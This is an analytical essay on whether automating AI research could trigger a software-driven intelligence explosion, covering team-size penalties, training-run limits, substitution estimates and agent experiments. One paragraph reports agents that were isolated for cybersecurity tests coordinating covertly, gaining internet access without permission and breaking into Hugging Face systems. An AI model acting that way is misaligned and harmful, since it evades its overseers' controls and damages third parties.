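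Teams can avoid duplication by talking, but that takes time too. Ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950, so the number of possible conversations grows roughly with the square of the team's size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends this relation to teams of people and AI systems. Labs limit these conversations by dividing staff into groups, but this works badly when a problem crosses group boundaries, as the hardest problems did in the *No Second Run* project.

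Some steps have to follow one another. A researcher who needs the result of one experiment to design the next cannot run both at once. Extra colleagues don't help, because they can only start other chains of experiments.

Finally, researchers wait for shared compute. Forethought cites interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If they are right, ten times as many researchers sharing the same chips would each work at 60% of their former speed and together get six times as much done. Six times is an upper estimate because it leaves out duplicated work and communication. Growth models usually represent scarce compute separately, through the elasticity of substitution, so including it in *λ* as well would count it twice.

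### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described the drawbacks of large teams in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He had added programmers to a project that was behind schedule, and later concluded that this had delayed it further. His generalisation, known as Brooks's law, is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need time to learn the project, experienced staff have to teach them, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

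Suppose ten programmers have four weeks of work left, or 40 person-weeks. Their manager adds five people, who each need three weeks of training, which takes up half of one experienced programmer's time. For three weeks the team does the work of 7.5 people and completes 22.5 person-weeks. All 15 then need another 1.2 weeks to finish, so the project takes 4.2 weeks instead of 4, even without any extra meetings.

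If eight weeks of work had remained, the same five recruits would have cut the time to 6.8 weeks. Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", and it applies best to projects near their end. AI research has no final deadline, so a lab has time to make up for the work it loses while training recruits. Brooks's law explains why a sudden expansion can backfire, but it doesn't imply any particular value of *λ* over several years.

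### A limit on how much work can happen at once

Even a severe penalty sets no upper limit on the pace of research. At *λ* = 0.5, a workforce a million times larger still makes progress a thousand times faster. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible and proposes an alternative in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

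Trammell's model keeps the usual assumption that ideas get harder to find, and adds an input called parallelisation technology, meaning whatever helps a lab divide work, carry it out, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include simulators that allow parallel testing and software that manages teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is the smaller of the raw research inputs and the amount that current parallelisation technology can put to use. If a lab's AI workforce grows a hundredfold while its tools can handle only ten times as much parallel work, effective effort rises tenfold.

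The outcome after full automation then depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves:

- If it keeps up with research inputs, the conventional models hold, and an explosion happens under the same conditions as before.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

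If there is a limit on parallel work, a historical estimate of *r* above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion with fixed inputs, though an estimate below 1 still rules one out. Past data may not reveal the limit. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers and equipment has usually been the tighter constraint, so the limit would have little effect until AI makes research labour abundant.

A lab has to choose its experiments, and good choices depend on earlier results. Even with many more chips, it could not run every possible experiment and keep the best result. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters, which has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, far too many even to store.

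Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and says that hardly anyone has studied the size of this constraint. The argument is convincing that a finite set of tools can coordinate only a finite amount of work, but it gives no reason to think the limit is close to the current size of research teams.

### How long training runs last

Training runs are the longest of the steps that have to happen in order. In a 2025 analysis of 38 large language models for Epoch AI, Emberson and Edelman found that training time at the frontier had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. They expect runs to stop getting longer at around nine months, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and algorithms.

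A simple calculation reproduces their limit. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training *T* years before it. A longer run performs more computation, in proportion to *T*. But an earlier start means older methods and chips, and Emberson and Edelman estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money, or about 4.05-fold together. The effective compute of the run is therefore proportional to

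*T* × 4.05<sup>−*T*</sup>

This is largest when *T* = 1/ln 4.05 ≈ 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, with an uncertainty range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If past trends continue, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. When runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless developers build large clusters faster or spread their runs over several sites.

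The nine-month limit on training runs comes from weighing the benefits of a longer run against its drawbacks, so it gets shorter when progress speeds up. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the longest worthwhile run would be about one month by the same formula. That run would use about an eighth of the computation on the same chips, but the faster algorithmic progress would make up for this in about ten weeks. Forethought simulated a version of its model in which developers use part of their software gains to shorten training in this way, and still found that more than three years of AI progress would probably happen in one year.

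Adding chips does not necessarily shorten a training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's data centre in Atlanta could complete about 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. This would be a large gain for a lab with 70 independent ideas to test, but a lab that needs each result before starting the next run would have to make each run faster. That depends on how well the computation within a run divides among chips.

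Repeatedly tuning one model avoids much of the wait for a new base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, the company's gains came from further training after the main run, especially reinforcement learning. But SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI had problems with its main training runs then, while its rivals gained a lot from larger ones. SemiAnalysis expected OpenAI to progress faster once it fixed those problems. Tuning let OpenAI keep improving its models, but probably more slowly than it would have with successful main runs.

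### The slow-corporation thought experiment

Nobody can yet observe a lab with hundreds of thousands of expert AI researchers. In a post from 2025, Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other direction and ask how much a lab would lose if its staff were fewer and slower. They compare three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute:

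| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier lab | Similar to today's frontier labs | Level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so one calendar year gives them 50 years of working time. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks similar, so it should also bring at least a tenfold speed-up, and Greenblatt's best guess is twentyfold. Chan and colleagues argue similarly that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers,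 or if they were a tenth as fast.

The comparison allows for a parallelisation penalty that gets worse with size. NormalCorp has five times the staff of SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times the staff of NormalCorp. These two steps have equal effects if *λ* is about 0.7 for the smaller teams and 0.3 for the larger ones, since 5<sup>0.7</sup> and 50<sup>0.3</sup> are both a little over 3. Forethought's formula gives similar speed-ups, about 11 for the first step and 23 for the second, before allowing for better staff. The agreement is weak support, because the formula's equal weights and its value of *λ* are also judgements.

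Greenblatt and Lifland consider the objection that the step down to SlowCorp and the step up to AutomatedCorp may not be symmetrical. A wheat farm with a hundredth of its water would lose most of its crop, but a hundred times as much water would hardly help. Similarly, in a CES function with equal weights on labour and compute, *σ* ≈ 0.71, and *λ* = 0.6 for team size, the step down cuts research effort 32-fold, while the step up raises it only 4.6-fold. Someone can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect only a modest gain from automation.

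They reply, as other critics of the CES function do, that research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, without either input becoming a hard limit. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), one reader counters that the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown in this way. The growth models differ on the same point.

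Another reader points out that labs have adapted their methods to the staff and chips they have. SlowCorp would do badly if it suddenly appeared today, but a company that had always worked under its conditions would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train models in a day. Part of SlowCorp's imagined loss therefore comes from the suddenness of the change. Sudden change would hold AutomatedCorp back too, though its researchers would have 50 years of working time to adapt.

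The thought experiment also leaves out some of the constraints. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore any difference in how long computations take from the researchers' point of view, and they assume that the AI researchers have enough variety in their ideas. The thought experiment gives good reason to expect large gains from faster and better thinking, but it can't show that AutomatedCorp would avoid waiting for training runs, because they assume the wait makes no difference.

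### Mergers, reorganisations and the division of chips

Companies reorganise their AI research partly to reduce these inefficiencies. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that one team backed by Google's computing resources would significantly speed up progress. The company announced its first Gemini models that December. Replacing two rival projects with one large one is consistent with the argument about duplicated work. But ChatGPT had recently made such models far more urgent for Google, and nobody knows how fast two separate laboratories would have moved.

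Meta brought its AI teams together as Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025, divided them into four groups in August, and cut about 600 jobs in October. Alexandr Wang, who leads the organisation, told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. This applies Brooks's argument about team size to shrinking a team, and it shows that managers at a frontier lab were concerned enough about the time teams spend communicating to give up staff. It is unclear whether the cuts made research faster, because Meta was also recruiting well-known researchers and buying many more chips.

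Some reorganisations move effort from one goal to another. The newsletter BEP Research reports that in 2026 Google DeepMind disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Some members moved to Gemini and others to Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind. A change like this may speed up work on Gemini even if the organisation as a whole becomes no more efficient.

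Disputes about chips can hold back one team without slowing a whole company. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Other projects could use the chips it did not receive.

In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas says that every team that trains base models has to divide its compute between research and scaling up the best method it already has. Large runs use chips that could test new ideas, but they also show which small-scale gains disappear at full size. Douglas adds that researchers have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is choosing among them with poor information.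 If this is typical, adding researchers would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested, while researchers with better judgement would make better use of the same chips.

### Whether AI agents avoid these costs

AI agents avoid some of the costs of human teams. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code, experiment logs and results. The training period behind Brooks's law almost disappears. AI researchers presumably won't leave to start rival companies either. Trammell expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many can work together.

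Duplication is worse, however, when agents are similar. In the example with ten ideas, a hundred copies that all prefer the same idea would cover only that one. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, a second copy of an agent likewise adds little. Trammell thinks that training agents differently could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Different instructions may already help. *Academia x Industry* points out that groups using agents to optimise the same kind of program may still use different strategies and prompts, so they still have something to combine.

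Human review can become a new bottleneck. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) reports an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-generated code and human review. With equal starting weights, the ceiling formula gives 2<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 1.26, so unlimited AI code with a fixed amount of review would raise output by only 26%. This limit applies only while people do the reviewing. A lab could let agents approve each other's work, but it would then know less about what they were doing.

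Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from each other. The agents set up a makeshift message board, coordinated their work, gained internet access without permission and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Agents can evidently organise themselves quickly, but a lab that restricts their communication to prevent such incidents gives up part of the agents' advantage over human teams.

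Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* concludes that a lab should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of its best human researcher. If the lab already has more good ideas than it can test, another equally good idea adds nothing. This is too strict as a general rule because, as Forethought argues, agents can also reduce the compute that experiments need. It is more persuasive for agents that contribute only ideas.

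Trammell proposes an experiment that could measure how these drawbacks and advantages balance. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period helps separate the losses from working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools increase the number of agents that can usefully work together.

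## Estimates from historical data on labs and algorithms

The growth models depend on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, *σ*, and the returns to research effort, *r*. Theory doesn't determine either value, so economists have tried to estimate both from the past decade of AI research, when labs hired many more people, bought far more chips and made their algorithms much more efficient. The published estimates fall on both sides of 1, the critical value for each.

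### How labs responded to cheaper compute

Whitfill and Wu infer *σ* from how much four labs raised their compute per employee as compute got cheaper relative to wages. In the CES function, the size of this response depends only on *σ*:

ln(*K*/*H*) = *σ* × ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

Here *K* is experiment compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of a unit of compute. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. Then *σ* is 1 if a lab responds by using ten times as much compute per employee, and 2 if it uses a hundred times as much.

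The data consist of 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Most involve some guesswork. The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu took wages from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps using job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Their price of compute is the rental price of the chips each lab was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

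Experiment compute was the hardest to measure, because labs don't publish it. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute of released models by three, for every lab and every year.

The estimate of *σ* from these data is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. If that estimate is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not prevent a software-driven explosion.

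The second version of the model assumes that research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models, which lowers the estimate of *σ* to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

### Why one assumption reverses the result

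The two versions differ on whether the input labs bought became cheaper or more expensive. A single calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. When one input can replace others, buyers usually spend a larger share on it as it gets cheaper, so this pattern suggests that compute and labour are substitutes.

But frontier training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. If a calculation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest run needs a thousand times as many calculations, an experiment of that size costs a hundred times as much. In this version, labs spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as those experiments became more expensive, which suggests that labs could not do without them.

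Both estimates rely on the ratio of one to three. This ratio is very uncertain, but its exact value matters little because the constant in the equation absorbs it. Epoch AI notes that the reported $1 billion for research was only part of a cost that OpenAI spread over several years, and that nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training. Epoch AI's guess for research in 2024 is $2 billion. Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research and development compute for every dollar on final training runs.

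Changes over time in the ratio of experiment compute to training compute are a more serious problem. Suppose compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages. An estimate of *σ* = 2.58 then means that experiment compute per employee rose about 380-fold. If experiment compute had fallen tenfold relative to training compute over those years, the true rise would be 38-fold and *σ* would be 1.58. There is no public data series for this ratio, so nobody can check whether it changed.

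The assumption is a bigger problem for the second estimate. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab can run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the result badly wrong. Training compute appears on both sides of the equation, so experiment compute drops out and the estimate depends only on how staff numbers moved with relative prices, with training compute held constant. The figure of −0.10 therefore provides no independent evidence about how many experiments the labs ran.

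Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the equation changes *σ*, which should not happen if the first version is right. This is a weak argument for the second version because they calculated experiment compute from training compute. Adding training compute could therefore easily change *σ* even if the first version were correct.

They also repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

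| Data or method | *σ* with raw compute | *σ* with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wage levels used to correct for other causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

With different compute prices, the first estimate falls below 1, which makes the inputs weak complements, though Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar. The practical difference may be small, because at *σ* = 0.89 the ceiling formula with equal weights still allows research effort to rise about 300-fold. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with values below 1.

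The raw-compute results give some support to the view that labs can replace compute with labour. The near-frontier results give little support to the opposite view, because the method assumes the number of experiments instead of measuring it. The idea behind the near-frontier results may still be right, as the history of Muon suggests.

### Estimates of the returns to research effort

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimate *r*, which compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research inputs. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate of *r* was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large enough to include values below 1.

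Counting papers leaves out compute, so Ho and Whitfill also made an estimate from OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled. In natural logarithms, these growth rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Compute accounted for about two thirds of research spending, so it gets two thirds of the weight:

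*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This value applies when labour and compute grow together, but in a software-driven explosion only labour grows. If *σ* is 1, labour's one-third weight reduces the effective returns to about 0.32. The same correction divides the paper-based estimates by three, so all of them fall below the threshold.

The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is very uncertain. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It puts the most likely rate at about tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. That estimate includes gains from better data and from tuning after the main training run.

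Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely partly because researchers often have only a few models to compare. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and it performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from these two models would imply that algorithms improve fivefold every month, or 244 million times in a year, which is implausible. Estimates also vary because some methods assume that all labs have equally good software at any given date. According to Epoch AI, removing this assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

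Combining Ho's range with the growth in OpenAI's inputs gives these values:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | *r* if labour and compute both grow | Effective returns if compute is fixed and *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

If compute and labour are substitutes, the middle column applies, and an efficiency gain of slightly more than threefold a year is enough for an explosion. If *σ* is 1, efficiency has to rise more than thirtyfold a year. A plausible correction to the rate of progress could therefore change the answer in the first case, but it would take a very large correction to change it in the second.

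The measures of research effort also leave out relevant work. A count of language papers, for example, misses the computer vision research that inspired the residual connections in language models. OpenAI's inputs likewise exclude the academic research that the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill think academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of the labs, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of *r*. But counting all academic ideas may overstate their contribution if many of them fail at the scale of frontier models.

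Most of the studies estimate the compute needed to train an AI model, but explosion models need estimates of the compute needed to run one, since the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on it. Training and running efficiency may improve at different rates. Finally, the underlying model was designed for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill warn that it may be badly wrong when research labour grows by orders of magnitude in a few years.

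### Algorithms that pay off mainly at large scale

Every estimate of *r* assumes that research effort produced the measured gains in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a large part of these gains came from buying more chips. The paper starts from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tries to trace this gain to particular innovations.

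Researchers removed innovations one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the innovations each cut compute by less than half. All the tested innovations together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the gains partly overlapped. Published estimates for other improvements, such as better datasets, raised the total to about 76. This left a factor of about 290 of the overall efficiency gain unexplained.

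The team then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew steadily with compute, while most other innovations each gave about the same benefit at every size. If the trend continues to the compute levels of 2023, the original transformer alone accounts for a 352-fold gain.

A second innovation, the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, also matters more at large scale. A lab with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more training data. An earlier rule, published in 2020, favoured larger models too strongly, and the resulting waste increased with the budget. The Chinchilla rule corrected this, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction produced a gain of a factor of 3.7 by 2023. The remaining innovations contribute a further factor of 2.6, which brings the total gain to a factor of about 3,360.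 The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale.

The transformer was introduced in 2017, but its measured advantage kept growing as labs bought more chips. By the same reconstruction, everything after the original transformer made training at most 9.6 times more efficient at 2023 scale (3.7 × 2.6), or less than 1.5-fold a year over six years. The original estimate was 2.8-fold a year. The lower figure is closer to what a lab with a fixed supply of compute could have expected, although it leaves out gains from better data and tuning.

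Whether there is any measured progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at exactly twice that of ordinary transformers of the same scale.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what this could mean for an intelligence explosion. Suppose capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, and *T*. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab gets more chips. Training compute would therefore cap capability, however good AI researchers were at finding algorithms.

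This limit is separate from a shortage of experiment compute. A lab might have plenty of chips for testing ideas and still be unable to use the best ideas in a full-size model. Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage of compute could prevent discoveries, because some innovations may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in small tests. The transformer, by contrast, was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM in some of their smallest models.

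Historical data may also make algorithms look more dependent on scale than they are. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs looked for methods that work well in large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. Some academic groups already look for methods that make better use of small runs. If the supply of compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers could do the same, but past data can't show how much they would find.

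The size of the effect is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10<sup>17</sup> calculations, while the conclusions extend to about 10<sup>23</sup>. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent innovations still account for most of the reconstructed gain if the difference in scaling between LSTMs and transformers is 25% larger or smaller. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The experiments give good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but much weaker evidence for a specific figure such as 88%.

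### Better data as a source of efficiency

Epoch AI also doubts that scale explains everything, because AI became more capable in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Its other main explanation is better data. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but the two designs do not look different enough to explain that gap.

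In a 2025 essay that Epoch AI discusses, Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter and rewrite the text, and choose much of it to teach the skills they want. They also pay a great deal for data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue by August 2025.

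Some of these gains come from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but a lab at the frontier has no stronger model whose outputs it can train on.

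Gundlach and colleagues attribute at most a threefold gain to data, because most of the older web datasets they considered were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. This does not directly contradict Millidge, because the threefold figure is for web text in the main training run, whereas much of the recent effort goes into artificial data and tasks for reinforcement learning.

If better data is the main source of progress, a shortage of compute matters less, because better data can improve a model without a larger training run. The bottleneck may instead be the people who write and check the data. AI could take over some of this work too. Ho and Whitfill suggest it could filter data, verify answers and help build reinforcement learning tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering probably brings a one-time gain, while the supply of data for later tuning may be easier to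 expand and automate.

These findings have opposite implications for estimates of *r*. Many existing estimates assume that efficiency triples every year, so they would be too low if it actually increases tenfold. But they also attribute to research gains that came from larger training runs, which makes them too high. After weighing both, Ho now considers a software-driven explosion less likely, but still sees about a 15% chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a year.

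### How close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues combine these estimates with a measure of how much AI helps researchers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a score about 15 points higher, and they assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Under that assumption, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points.

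They set *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year. At that value, acceleration sustains itself only if a 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by more than 1%. A 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.065 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 15). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

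The actual effect appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09<sup>16</sup> ≈ 4.

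Even 9% is probably too high for this period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely exaggerated, and a twofold gain would be only 4.4% per point. Experiments also don't speed up as much as staff do. With Ho and Whitfill's one-third weight on labour, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

But the threshold could also be too high. If efficiency rises tenfold a year and inputs still triple, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If efficiency only doubles each year, the threshold rises to 24%. Newer figures for compute could also raise or lower the threshold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If experiment compute grew at that rate, the threshold would be about 14%.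 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year, which would raise the threshold to about 18% if experiment compute grew as fast.

The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, while the condition depends on the effect of the next point. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent effect would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, and that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that AI has become much more valuable in research.

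The calibration is therefore modest evidence that AI had not started a self-sustaining acceleration by September 2026. It does little to show that AI is far from the threshold, because the uncertainty is larger than the gap between 9% and 15%. Crossing the threshold might bring only a temporary growth spurt.

### What better lab figures could settle

In the past decade, staff, compute, training runs and algorithmic efficiency all grew together, so their effects are hard to separate. A software-driven explosion would require research labour to grow perhaps a thousandfold while compute stayed the same. No lab has been in that position, and more years of similar data would not show what would happen in it.

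Better figures could still correct some of the largest errors. A yearly record of how labs divide their compute between experiments and final training runs would replace the assumed ratio of one to three. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for staff numbers that distinguish researchers from engineers, and the training compute of models released since 2024. To estimate AI's effect on research, they want to know what share of technical advances AI produces and how much compute labs use to run AI researchers. They found no public data on that compute use.

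Some labs' financial figures are becoming public. Epoch AI can divide the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute and staff, but it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs. Estimates would also require labs to publish an index of the prices they pay for each input, because the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest an easier way to get evidence, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or twice as much of both. The answers would show which input labs need more at present, but they would reveal little about *σ*, because doubling the researchers has nearly the same effect whether *σ* is 0.71 or 1. Asking about ten times as many researchers would be more useful, since the two cases then differ enough for a manager to notice.

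## Experiments on AI research and software tasks

Experiments can separate the effects of inputs that grew together in the historical data, because the experimenter chooses which input to change. So far, researchers have run them mostly on small problems, such as speeding up a short training program or fixing bugs in existing software. The results range from a 70-fold speed-up to a 19% slowdown, because the tasks and the AI models differ so much.

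### Speeding up a small training program

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small language model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. The AI rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

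The exact multiples are less certain than they look. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that past runs had used several types of processor, so scores depended partly on which type a run used. When the company repeated the test on a single type in June 2026, it measured speed-ups of about 4 times for Opus 4, 61 times for Mythos Preview and 70 times for Mythos 5. It also listed its previously published result for Mythos Preview as 42 times, not 52. Another factor is how long a model keeps optimising. Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 33 times, compared with 51 times for the older Opus 4.7, because it usually stopped after one round of further optimisation.

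Anthropic warns that these figures do not represent a speed-up of real AI training. The multiple depends on how wasteful the starting program is, and frontier labs have already removed much of the waste from theirs.

The comparison with people is more informative. On this well-defined task, AI went within a year from slightly below what a skilled person achieves in a few hours to far above it. But the human baseline ends at eight hours, so it doesn't show how far someone would get in a month. By September 2026 Anthropic had stopped running such tests because recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

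### The budget at which people overtake agents

The NanoGPT speedrun starts from a program with much less waste. It is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible on eight chips, and Muon was invented for it. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than 2 minutes.

In July 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, used the speedrun to compare spending on people with spending on AI agents. Agents tend to make quick progress and then stall, while people keep improving the program. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget above which people achieve more than the agent for the same money.

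To estimate how long improvements take people, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. These records took about 142 hours and produced a total improvement of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. After METR corrected for the model's tendency to guess too low, this gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The true cost is probably higher, because contributors also borrowed ideas from published research and spent time discussing them with each other.

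The effort needed for a 1% gain stayed about the same while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the research equation, this would put *φ* close to 1, meaning that past progress had not slowed the growth rate. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The two contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved but the remaining ideas were harder to find, and these changes may have cancelled out.

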